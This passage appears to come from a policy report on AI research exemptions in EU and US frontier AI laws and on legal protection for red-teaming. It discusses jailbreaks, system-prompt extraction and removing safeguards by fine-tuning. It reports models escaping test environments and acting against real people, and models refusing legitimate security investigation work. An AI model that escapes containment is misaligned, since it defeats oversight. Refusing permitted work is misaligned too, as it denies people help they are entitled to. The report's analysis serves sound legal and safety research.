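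The Commission repeated the point when it announced its plans for 2026. In the statement, reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, it mentioned requests for clearer guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), especially for pre-clinical research and product development. By late July 2026 the Commission had issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk and final ones on transparency, but it does not appear to have published its guidance on the research exemptions yet.

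No court had interpreted either exemption when Wernick and Meding's paper appeared in 2026. The first case might well concern a general-purpose model, since the delay doesn't affect the rules for those models and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Wernick and Meding want the Commission to state when academic publication triggers the Act, and whether researchers can limit their liability by restricting what others do with a model. They also want companies to be excluded from any new freedom for researchers if they would use it to avoid a provider's duties. The requests the Commission singled out came mainly from medical research, so its guidance may not cover a frontier company's internal use of an unreleased model.

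## US state and federal frontier AI rules

The EU's exemptions depend on the purpose and stage of the research, but American rules on frontier models use different tests. New York exempts its own universities. California and Illinois exempt no universities, but they put the main duties on developers with large revenues. The White House's voluntary testing scheme leaves out models whose weights anyone can download.

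Under the state laws, a company can gain the most when another organization trains the model. New York's legislature drafted a partial fix in 2025 but then dropped it.

### The transfer clause in New York's 2025 bill

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). It applied to "large developers", which had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol and keep detailed records of its tests. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths from a weapon the model helped someone make.

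The bill put its research exemption in the definition of a large developer. Accredited colleges and universities did not count as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. If a model's owner transferred full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell the model, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties.

A university that spent $150 million training a frontier model for academic research would have had no obligations under the bill. If a company then bought all the rights to the model, it would have needed a safety protocol before deploying it, just as if it had trained the model itself.

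However, the company could easily have avoided the clause by taking an exclusive licence and letting the university keep the right to use the model in teaching. Because the university would have retained some rights, the duties would not have moved to the company. Universities usually license their inventions instead of selling them, so the clause would not have covered the most common kind of technology transfer. It also would not have covered a model that a university published openly, because no single recipient would have held full rights.

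The clause also had a drafting problem. It covered transfers by a "person", and the bill's definition of that word listed companies, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization", so it might not have covered a sale by a state university.

### What the 2026 replacement changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump issued an executive order meant to curb such state laws, according to Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026), in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*. The final law was to follow California's closely. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Hochul signed in March 2026, replaces the 2025 text with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new text does not ban deploying an unreasonably risky model, and it cuts the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to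 $3 million for later ones.

Section 1426 of the new text exempts accredited universities only if they are in New York State. A Massachusetts university whose frontier model operated in New York could therefore fall under the law. The section also exempts the Empire AI computing consortium, without limiting that exemption to academic research.

S. 8828 has no clause that passes duties to whoever acquires a university's model, though some law-firm notes still report one. Its only rule on transfer concerns the disclosure statement that a large frontier developer must file with the state. The statement names the developer's main owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it when ownership of the model changes. The state can fine "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a required statement. An official might try to use that wording against a buyer, but only large frontier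 developers are required to file.

The new law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training. This affects buyers differently:

- A company that has already trained a frontier model of its own is a frontier developer. It must publish a transparency report before deploying "a new frontier model", and the law doesn't say that the company must have trained that particular model.
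- A company that has never trained one can buy a university's model, sell access to it and owe nothing, however large the company is.

The second company would probably want to adapt the model before selling it, and the law is unclear about whether that would make it a developer. Training compute includes both the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), so a buyer that does a small amount of fine-tuning could count as having trained a frontier model. But New York's test also depends on whether "the person has used" the required amount of computing, which suggests that the university's share shouldn't count against the buyer. The EU's rules are at least clear on this point, because they set a one-third threshold for further training.

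### Who pays for Empire AI and who may use it

Empire AI gives academic researchers in New York a shared supercomputer at the University at Buffalo. Under the New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024), Empire AI is a non-profit corporation that runs a state-owned research institute. The consortium's ten members include Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the state and city university systems.

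Most of Empire AI's funding is public. The early plan was for up to $275 million from the state and more than $125 million from the founding institutions and private partners, according to *Empire AI*, a page for users at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The private partners included the Simons Foundation, which donated the first machine, and Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP. By mid-2025 the total had passed $500 million, with up to $340 million from the state, according to the business newspaper CNYBJ. Secunda chairs the board, according to *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026), published by the governor's office. None of the funders named here is a frontier AI developer.

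HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), a study for the project's supporters, counted 139 academic projects, including 34 at Columbia and 27 at Cornell. Empire AI's July 2025 terms of use require each project's leader to be on the faculty or staff of a member institution. Other users must be associated with a member, and everyone must live in the United States unless the executive director approves an exception. A company engineer with a visiting post and a university email address might qualify without an exception.

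Companies may also benefit more openly. While the state was deciding whether to fund Empire AI, the technology trade group Tech:NYC argued in its *Memo of Support* (2024) that smaller businesses could develop AI in partnership with the consortium. Empire AI claims no rights in users' data, which belongs to the project and its leader under their university's policies. A professor's university can therefore license a model trained at Empire AI to a company in the usual way.

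The New York State Senate's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2024) requires a state agency to publish a yearly report, starting in May 2027, that names the private-sector partners and counts the small businesses given access. But the agency doesn't have to list who paid for each project or which company received the results, which an official would need to know to detect commercial capture.

For now, the exemption frees very little work from the law, because Empire AI's machines are too small to train a frontier model from scratch in a reasonable time. The second machine, Beta, has 288 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to HR&A Advisors. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, Beta would have to run continuously for about 11 years to reach 10^26 operations. The next machine, Gamma, should be at least five times as powerful as the first two together, but it would still need about two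 years with no other users.

Fine-tuning is a more realistic concern. If someone published the weights of a model above the threshold, a professor could use Beta to remove its safeguards with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. The result would still be a frontier model, because the computing total includes the original training run.

The exemption also covers only the consortium and the institute, not everyone who uses their computers. A start-up that trained a model on Empire AI's machines would itself be the developer, so it couldn't rely on the consortium's exemption. A university would have to rely on its own exemption, which covers only academic research. The consortium's blanket exemption would matter most if it began training models in its own name, perhaps for a business partner.

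In a May 2025 letter published by the R Street Institute (2025), several associations that opposed the RAISE Act supported Empire AI but objected to the bill's exemption for it. The version the legislature passed in June didn't mention Empire AI, but the exemption appeared again in the 2026 replacement.

### The AI Alliance's campaign against the bill

New York University and Cornell belong to both Empire AI and the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that campaigned against the RAISE Act. The Alliance's corporate members include Meta, IBM and Intel. Field reported for The Verge that the group's ads began on 23 November 2025 and may have reached more than two million people. In the ads, the group claimed that the Act would "stifle job growth" and slow an industry with 400,000 high-tech jobs in New York.

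The AI Alliance (2025) had set out its reasons in a letter to legislative leaders on 10 June:

- A developer that publishes a model can't control what others do with it, so it can't foresee and prevent every misuse.
- Developers would stop offering large open models in New York, and start-ups would have to pay for a substitute or use something worse.
- Training compute is a poor measure of risk, because smaller models keep getting better.
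- Writing safety protocols would take effort away from existing safety work.

The argument about open models is the most serious. A developer can withdraw a hosted model or add a filter after release, but it can't recall files that people have already downloaded. A ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk would therefore have been hardest on open developers. Whether that was a fault depends on the model, since being unable to recall a model is also a good reason to take more care before releasing it.

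The letter overstated the burden in other places. It suggested that start-ups would face obligations for building AI derived from frontier models. The 2025 bill counted some derived models as frontier models if their developers trained them on a larger model's output and spent more than $5 million on computing. But a start-up that spent $6 million this way would still have been far below the $100 million in total spending that made a company a large developer. The letter also warned of liability for later harms, but the bill excluded harm by another person unless the developer's conduct was a substantial factor and the developer could have foreseen and reasonably prevented the harm.

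The universities' part in the campaign is unclear. Both versions of the law exempted academic research at New York University and Cornell, so its direct duties would have had little effect on them. They could still have worried about losing the open models their researchers use. Field asked several member universities whether they knew about the advertisements, and none explained its position. Some had ties to AI companies. Northeastern, for example, had an agreement with Anthropic that gave 50,000 students and staff access to its model Claude. Such ties don't show that a company directed any university's view, or even that the universities approved the campaign.

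It is also hard to attribute the rewrite to the advertisements. They were cheap, and Field noted that a political committee with much richer backers was also attacking one of the bill's sponsors. Hochul had her own reasons to match California's law, which was itself weaker after technology industry lobbying, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

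### Revenue in place of a university exemption

California's SB 53 and Illinois's Public Act 104-0538, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, have no exemption for universities. Their heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a term that excludes small developers through a $500 million revenue threshold. New York's new law has the same threshold and also exempts universities.

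| | New York's 2025 bill | New York from 2027 | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities exempt? | Yes, for academic research | Yes, for academic research, if in New York | No | No |
| Who has the main duties? | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
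| Can a developer's own use count as deployment? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Which outside access is not deployment? | For training, developing or evaluating the model, evaluating other frontier models, or complying with the law | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Mainly for researching, developing or evaluating the model |

With a revenue test, officials don't have to decide what counts as academic. But revenue is weak evidence of why someone is training a model. The test could cover a rich university doing pure science but not a well-funded start-up with almost no sales.

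### Why a company's non-profit partner may not be its affiliate

The $500 million test includes affiliates so that a company can't avoid it by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. But all three state laws define an affiliate by direct or indirect control, not by funding.

In American company law, control generally means the power to direct an organization's management and policies, through votes, a contract or other means. A non-profit has no shareholders, and its trustees usually run it. A company that pays for most of a non-profit's work but can't appoint or overrule its trustees may have great influence over it without controlling it.

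Suppose a software company has $20 billion in yearly sales and has never trained a frontier model. It gives $300 million to a non-profit laboratory whose other income is $10 million. The laboratory trains a model above the threshold and licenses it to the company. Under the Illinois definitions, the following would happen:

1. The company doesn't control the laboratory, so the two are not affiliates and their revenues are not added together.
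2. The laboratory's own revenue is $310 million. It is a frontier developer but not a large one.
3. The laboratory must publish basic facts about the model when it deploys it, and it must report serious incidents. It doesn't need a safety framework, a published summary of catastrophic risks or an outside audit.
4. The company did not train the model, so it is not a frontier developer at all.

If the company could appoint most of the trustees, the laboratory's total would rise to more than $20 billion and it would have all the duties of a large developer, even though the model, the money and the eventual product would be the same.

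The fines widen the gap, because the main civil penalties in both Illinois and New York apply only to large frontier developers. The laboratory in the example would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours, but the state could not impose those penalties if the laboratory failed to report.

Lawmakers had a sensible reason to define affiliates by control rather than funding. If any large grant made two bodies affiliates, a university that took money from three AI companies might count as part of all three. Lawyers also already know how to apply a control test. But the test was designed for groups of companies, in which the owner usually has both the money and the votes, whereas non-profits separate funding from voting power.

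The Illinois General Assembly included other language that a state might use against such an arrangement, and New York's law has nearly the same language. A "person" can be a "group of persons acting in concert", so the attorney general could argue that the company and the laboratory were a single developer. A frontier developer can also be someone who "initiates the training" of a model, which might describe a company that orders and pays for the run, though that phrase may be meant to cover only developers whose training is still in progress. A contract that let the company choose the laboratory's projects and veto its staff could also amount to control.

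These arguments would be easier to make if officials knew about the funding. New York's new office for frontier AI can consider extra reporting requirements, so it could ask large developers to list the model training they pay for elsewhere. That requirement wouldn't cover a company like the one in the example, which isn't a developer.

### When giving someone a model is not deployment

New York's and Illinois's definitions of deployment, like California's, exclude access given mainly for certain research or testing. Without this exclusion, a company would have to publish a transparency report about an unreleased model before lending it to an outside tester, and many companies would probably stop lending models.

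The exclusion depends on the "primary purpose" of the access, so, as with any purpose test, a company could try to pass off commercial use as evaluation. For example, it could give an unreleased model to 40 business customers under contracts that call them evaluators. The customers might use it in their daily work for six months and send a short comment each month. An official would want to know whether the customers paid, whether their access had an end date, and whether they used the model's output in their own products. None of the laws lists such factors.

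Small differences in wording also affect honest researchers. California and New York exclude access for "developing or evaluating" the model, and Illinois adds "researching". A university group that studies how a model stores facts internally is clearly researching it but may not be evaluating it, so the group would be safer under the Illinois wording. Even in Illinois, the research has to be about the model, so the exclusion wouldn't apply to a drug company that uses an unreleased model to look for new medicines.

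New York's 2025 bill was broader in one way, because it also excluded access for evaluating other frontier models from counting as deployment. A tester might want to use one company's unreleased model to attack another company's model and test its defences. Under the current laws, lending the unreleased model for this could count as deployment, because the main purpose would not be to evaluate the model being lent.

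The 2025 bill was stricter about a company's use of its own models. It treated using a model as deployment unless the developer was training, developing or evaluating that model, testing other frontier models or complying with the law. Engineers who used a finished model to write code for its successor would therefore have triggered the safety duties. The current New York and Illinois laws don't treat internal use as deployment, but they require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This gives the states regular information about unreleased models, but the developers write the assessments themselves.

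### Voluntary federal tests and the exclusion of open models

President Trump's 2026 executive order on AI testing gives the federal government no power to approve or block a frontier model's release. The order lets companies give national security agencies early access to their models within a voluntary 30-day review window, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In early August, the White House finalised a framework for testing the models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

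Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not published the framework, the measures it would use or a starting date. It had still not released the framework when CBS News later published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

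This exemption depends on the form of release, not on whether the developer is a university or a company or whether the model is for research. There are reasonable arguments for the exemption. Many open models come from small teams that have no staff to deal with security agencies. Independent researchers can examine an open model as soon as it is released, without asking the developer for access, so government tests may add less. The AI Alliance's warning about New York's bill also applies, because developers might publish fewer models if each release involved a government review.

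The arguments against exempting open-weight models from review are stronger for the most capable models. A model that can break into a company's network is just as dangerous if its weights are public, and may be more so, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't see what they do with it. Testing before release is also more useful for an open model than for a hosted one, because the developer can't correct mistakes later. *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a column in the Japanese technology publication クラウド Watch, called the dividing line strange.

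A company would gain little by abusing the exemption now, because it can simply decline a voluntary test. The incentive would grow if Congress or an agency made the tests compulsory and kept the exemption. A developer could then publish the weights of a capable model to avoid the review, and earn money from hosting the model or selling support contracts. The EU avoids this by ending its relief for open-source models once a model poses systemic risk. A US exemption could similarly cover open models only while their hacking ability stays below a stated level. Someone would have to measure that ability before release, but a short screening test would be much less of a burden than a full review.

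### Federal proposals and the state exemptions

Members of Congress have also proposed wider laws on AI, including the FRONTIER Act and a draft called the Great American AI Act. A federal law could override the state rules completely, and its research exemption would then replace New York's.

Federal action could also affect state laws without overriding them. New York lets its AI office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois goes further and lets a developer satisfy its whole Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. To qualify, the federal rule must include similar incident reporting and independent audits, which a voluntary testing framework is unlikely to do.

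This arrangement saves companies from doing the same paperwork twice, but it could bring a federal loophole into Illinois law. If Congress passed a qualifying law that exempted all "pre-commercial research", a developer might argue that it had followed the federal rule by filing nothing about such a project. Illinois could respond that the developer is in compliance only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standards, and that an exempt project meets none. The state could avoid this dispute by announcing, when it designates a federal law, that work exempt from that law remains subject to the Illinois Act.

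## Legal protection for red-teaming

The American state laws let a developer give an outside tester access to a model without triggering the duties that apply to deployment. This protects the developer but not people who test a released model uninvited. They have to rely on a mixture of policies, exemptions and company promises, most of which were originally meant to protect computer security research.

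Most of these protections use an activity test, so a company can qualify as easily as a university.

### What an outside tester risks

A student who tries to make a company's chatbot write fake bank emails, intending to publish the tricks that work, has probably broken the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) examined the policies of seven developers and found that the terms of most popular systems prohibited the methods that published safety research relies on, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

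The most likely penalty for red-teaming is losing the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was showing that its image generator copied existing works, and kept his subscription fees. A ban can also end a researcher's other projects if they need the same account.

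Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing milder subjects or by sharing their findings only with close contacts. Others study models such as Meta's Llama, which they can run on their own machines, although far more people may use closed models. This evidence comes from informal conversations among Longpre's co-authors and their colleagues. The co-authors admit that the sample leaves out anyone who had already given up on such research.

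Lawsuits are less likely but much more expensive. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, covers people who enter a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Companies can sue under it, and prosecutors can bring charges. It is unclear how the Act applies to someone who types a misleading prompt into an account the company gave them. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act separately forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. In early 2024 OpenAI argued in court that *The New York Times* had in effect hacked its model while gathering evidence for a copyright case.

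### The Justice Department's charging policy

In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. The person doesn't need a university post. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the system's owner is not acting in good faith.

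The policy's text expressly rules out any right that researchers could enforce, as noted in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) by disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for people who find and report security flaws. If a prosecutor ignored the policy, the researcher could not have the case dismissed for that reason alone. The department could also withdraw the policy without asking Congress. Because the policy is only an instruction to federal prosecutors, a developer can still sue a researcher, and a state can still prosecute one under its own law.

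The policy is also limited to security. Evidence that a hiring system is biased toward men is important, but it may not count as a security flaw.

### The copyright exemption for security research

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions from section 1201, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption covers good-faith security research, on terms much like the charging policy's. The researcher must either have lawfully acquired the device that runs the software or have permission from the owner or operator of the computer system.

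In 2021 the Copyright Office stopped requiring research to comply with every other law to qualify for the copyright exemption, according to GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021). Under the old wording, a minor breach of an unrelated law could have disqualified a researcher. Those other laws still apply, so a researcher who meets every condition of the exemption can still face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Section 1201 also still prohibits distributing tools for breaking digital locks, even to people who could lawfully use them.

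The same set of exemptions strictly limits who may do a different kind of research. Researchers at non-profit universities may break the digital locks on films and e-books to analyse them in bulk by computer. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) widened this slightly to let researchers from other non-profit universities log in to a collection but not download it. Companies can't use this exemption. The stricter rule makes some sense, since the collections contain complete works that someone could resell, while a security report usually contains very little of the software it describes.

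### The 2024 refusal of an exemption for AI research

In the 2024 round, petitioner Jonathan Weiss requested an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, and others wanted it to cover research into "trustworthiness" more broadly, including discriminatory, sexual or infringing output. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

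The Register agreed that the research was valuable but recommended refusing the exemption, mainly because the testers didn't seem to need it. In the Register's view, their usual techniques probably didn't break a digital lock in the sense of section 1201:

| What the tester does | Why section 1201 probably doesn't apply |
|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban | A valid password satisfies the lock and doesn't break it |
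| Spaces out requests to stay under a limit on how many a user may send | The tester is complying with the limit |
| Writes a jailbreak prompt | The system processes it like any other prompt |
| Trains the model further until its safeguards weaken | Harmless training can have the same effect, so the safeguards aren't an effective lock |

The Copyright Office concluded that the obstacle for researchers was the companies' control of their own platforms. An exemption from section 1201 would not have stopped Midjourney from closing Southen's account. The Office also noted that Longpre and colleagues gave no example of a project abandoned because of section 1201. It worried that an unnecessary exemption could lead people to infer that any testing outside its terms was illegal.

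The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, disagreed about jailbreaks that extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that developers often give a model and train it not to reveal. The agency thought that these jailbreaks do get past a lock. It also gave more weight to academics who said that fear of section 1201 had discouraged them.

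The Library of Congress (2024) adopted final rules based on the Register's advice, effective 28 October 2024. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the finding that common techniques probably don't violate section 1201, but stressed that AI researchers still had no clear safe harbour. A safe harbour is a legal or contractual promise that nobody will punish conduct that meets stated conditions. The Register's opinion is useful to a tester's lawyer, but a judge could still side with the telecommunications agency. The opinion also doesn't cover a tester who breaks encryption to study a model for bias.

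The refusal was probably right about section 1201. It left the more common problem, the terms of service, to Congress and the companies.

### The rulemaking now open

Four petitions asked the Copyright Office to renew the exemption for security research in the next round, which will run from October 2027 to October 2030. *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (Specter, 2026), filed on 24 August, describes work on voting machines, smartphones and home routers. In it, Michael Specter, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argues that people still use the threat of lawsuits to silence researchers, and cites a 2026 study of researchers' experiences of legal risk.

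Renewal now looks likely, because the U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October 2026 that the Register intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The Office sorted that exemption and the proposals for new or wider ones into ten classes. Supporters must send their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with final replies due a month later.

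A simple renewal would keep the exemption limited to security flaws. In 2024 the Register had invited AI researchers to return with evidence that section 1201 itself was obstructing them. In August, disclose.io also urged security researchers who use frontier models to say so in their comments, because the Register decides only on the evidence people submit.

### Whether companies have misused these protections

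Opponents of the 2024 petition said the exemption could be misused commercially. A lawyer for a group of copyright owners objected that it was "not limited to noncommercial users" and that people might get at creative works and use them however they liked. The Register did not base the refusal on this prediction.

Nobody appears to have documented a case of a company using the security exemption or the charging policy as cover for ordinary commercial work. This carries some weight because copyright owners can object when exemptions come up for renewal every three years. Opponents of the exemption for medical device repair objected strongly enough to send it back for a full review, while the security exemption drew no such opposition. But copyright owners mostly look for piracy, and they might never notice a company misusing the exemption in its own laboratory.

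Much commercial use of a research exemption is legitimate. Banks pay security firms to attack their systems, and many software companies pay strangers who report flaws. Limiting the exemption to universities would exclude most of the people who do this work for a living.

The protections also give a company little to sell, because they excuse breaking a lock or probing a system but don't grant any right to the software inside. An AI model's answers are themselves valuable, so the temptation to misuse an exemption may be stronger. A developer could send a rival's model two million difficult questions, call the exercise red-teaming, and train its own model on the replies. This should fall outside the charging policy's definition, because the developer would not be using the results mainly for security or safety. But an investigator would have to find out where the replies went, and might see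 nothing unusual in the questions. A safe harbour for AI testing should therefore ban training on the output, except where the training is part of the safety research.

### Ten state bills and Connecticut's definition

disclose.io reviewed ten bills on frontier AI in seven states. Four are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None makes testers liable for anything, and none has a safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model. New York's exemption for universities frees them from a developer's duties but doesn't protect them when they test someone else's model, and independent researchers get no equivalent.

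The bills affect testers indirectly, by specifying which dangers large developers must plan for. Michigan's HB 4668 includes a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", which doesn't distinguish between a criminal and a hired tester who uses a model. California's law and several others cover only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That excludes attacks in which a person directs each step, but it could include an automated scan that runs overnight with the system owner's permission.

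Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or makes a system unreliable or unavailable. A test that the owner has authorised is therefore not a cyberattack.

Connecticut's definition still protects testers much less than a safe harbour would. Suppose a hospital hires a freelance tester to break into its appointment system, and the tester asks a frontier model to help write the attack. Under the definition, the developer doesn't have to count this work among the catastrophic risks in its safety framework. The developer may still block the request or close the tester's account, because the law doesn't require it to serve anyone. A safe harbour would forbid the developer from treating the authorised test as misuse.

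The definition would be even less useful to the student with the bank emails, who is testing the model itself without the developer's permission. A jailbreak doesn't normally damage data or bring down a service, so it probably isn't a cyberattack either, but the student can still lose their account.

Ordinary security testing also falls far below the level of harm these bills address, usually dozens of deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. disclose.io concedes this, but is concerned that developers block whole categories of requests because they can't tell from a single request whether it will lead to such harm. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledged that research and misuse can look alike without more context, and suggested filters, account monitoring, and earlier access for "verified" organisations.

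Developers were already using such filters before most of these laws existed. In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, were investigating a break-in and had to run an open-weight model on their own computers because commercial models refused to help. There is no direct evidence that the state laws have made the filters stricter, and disclose.io presents that part of its argument as an inference.

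disclose.io wants other states to copy Connecticut's wording and add a sentence stating that the law doesn't require developers to restrict, refuse or monitor good-faith research on systems that the user may test. This would stop a company's lawyers from blaming the statute for a refusal. It would still leave the company free to refuse.

### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. Under one, the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue good-faith researchers who followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the work had been done in good faith.

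The technical safe harbour covers testers' accounts. The company would try not to penalise good-faith testers, offer an open appeal if it suspended one by mistake, and restore the account if the appeal succeeded. The company could not reject research for being against its interests.

In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company's rules cover
- report flaws promptly, and usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days
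- avoid damaging systems or harming users
- stop if they came across other people's private data, report it and delete their copies.

These conditions apply to companies as well as professors. Malicious users would gain little from the protection, because a researcher might have to show afterwards, in court if necessary, that the work had met the conditions. Longpre and colleagues also insist that the company whose model is being tested must not make the final decision about whether a researcher acted in good faith. When they wrote, Meta and Anthropic kept that decision for themselves in their existing safe harbours for security research.

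A developer can't easily tell a tester from a criminal as their prompts arrive. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest letting universities, non-profits or a public research programme approve testers in advance. Each approved organisation would get its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

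This solution would bring back some of the problems of a status test. An independent tester would need a university or non-profit to vouch for them, and it might be reluctant to take responsibility for a stranger. The developer could also choose only friendly partners, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. A right of appeal to someone outside the company would be fairer to independent testers, but it would help them only after they had lost access.

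Before the paper was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour for security research to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear, and the word "academic" could exclude a freelance tester. A company's promise also protects testers only from civil claims by that company, so prosecutors could still bring criminal charges.

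The proposal doesn't seem to have become standard practice. In August 2026 disclose.io reported that several developers voluntarily ran programmes for outside researchers, but it was still asking the developers to publish how researchers could qualify.

### Trusted-access programmes

Developers have since created programmes for models that are unusually good at hacking. disclose.io's weekly bulletin, *Policy Pulse* (2026), describes three from early September:

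- OpenAI put the advanced hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra behind a vetting programme called Daybreak Blue.
- Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber only to "trusted defenders" in its Fairwind Program. It said it was working with more than 650 partners, including large security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.
- Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to trusted-access programmes, after incidents in which earlier models had escaped from their test environments.

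Companies have good reason to be selective about who gets access to models like GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, the model found two previously unknown software flaws without help and broke out of a web browser's protective barrier. If a company gave such a model to everyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals would get it too. Security firms that protect thousands of customers are a sensible first group to receive access.

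But the developer decides who counts as a trusted defender, and when the bulletin appeared neither OpenAI nor Google had published its criteria. According to *Policy Pulse*, these programmes shut out independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. That may be an overstatement, because without published criteria outsiders can't tell how many of these people applied or why a company refused them. For the same reason, a refused applicant can't show that the decision was unfair.

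A researcher who has published an embarrassing report about a developer is in a particularly weak position, because they may need that company's approval to test its next model. Even if the company rejects no one, researchers who expect to apply again have a reason to phrase their findings gently. Longpre and colleagues had already described a widespread impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its research programme, and some applicants to such programmes never heard back. These impressions came from a small group, but researchers who need a developer's approval have the same incentive to soften their findings as testers whom the developer pays.

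Most partners in these programmes want to use the model to protect their own or their customers' systems, and may have little interest in whether its safeguards work. A developer could have hundreds of trusted partners and no independent critics. It would be better to reserve separate places for people who test the model itself, with published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a reviewer whom the developer doesn't employ. EU regulators already decide which researchers may see a platform's internal data, but their slow start suggests that a public reviewer would need more staff and a shorter timetable.

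### Permission by name in the United Kingdom

The UK's Computer Misuse Act has no defence for good-faith security research. An amendment before a House of Lords committee in September 2026 would require the government to report within 12 months on whether researchers need one. The committee had not reached the amendment after two sittings, according to *Policy Pulse*. A defence proposed earlier would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers, according to the bulletin's June issue (*Policy Pulse* (2026)).

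Britain has chosen to authorise particular bodies to test whether image models will produce child sexual abuse material. Making or possessing such an image is a crime, even if a computer generated it, so a tester who successfully prompted a model for one would create an illegal image. Good faith doesn't solve this problem, and a developer can't waive the criminal law in its terms of service.

In November 2025 the government announced a change to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to carry out these tests. It gave as an example the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed. The tests can also check a model's safeguards against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The developer can then correct a fault before releasing the model, instead of waiting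 for someone to report the images.

Authorising testers by name gives them more certainty than the American policies do, because they know before they start that their work is lawful. Testers don't have to be non-profits, so a company can test its own model. The government also knows whom to inspect if images leak. American law similarly requires a cabinet secretary's authority for smallpox research.

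The drawback is that nobody outside the authorised bodies may do the tests, however careful they are. David Thiel's search of the LAION-5B dataset shows that outsiders can do some research without handling the images, but he was looking for links to known material, and his method can't show what a model would generate. A small group with a new way of defeating a model's safeguards would have to persuade an authorised body to try it. This restriction is reasonable when the test itself produces illegal images of children, but it would be much harder to justify for a student who wants to know whether a chatbot will write a fraudulent email.

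## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the incidents of 2026

People who red-team a chatbot uninvited usually test the public version, with all its safeguards on. A dangerous-capability evaluation often needs the same model with some safeguards switched off, which makes the test riskier than ordinary use. By the end of July 2026, a developer, a government institute and a commercial testing firm had each discovered that models they were testing had acted against real people or companies.

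### Why testers switch safeguards off

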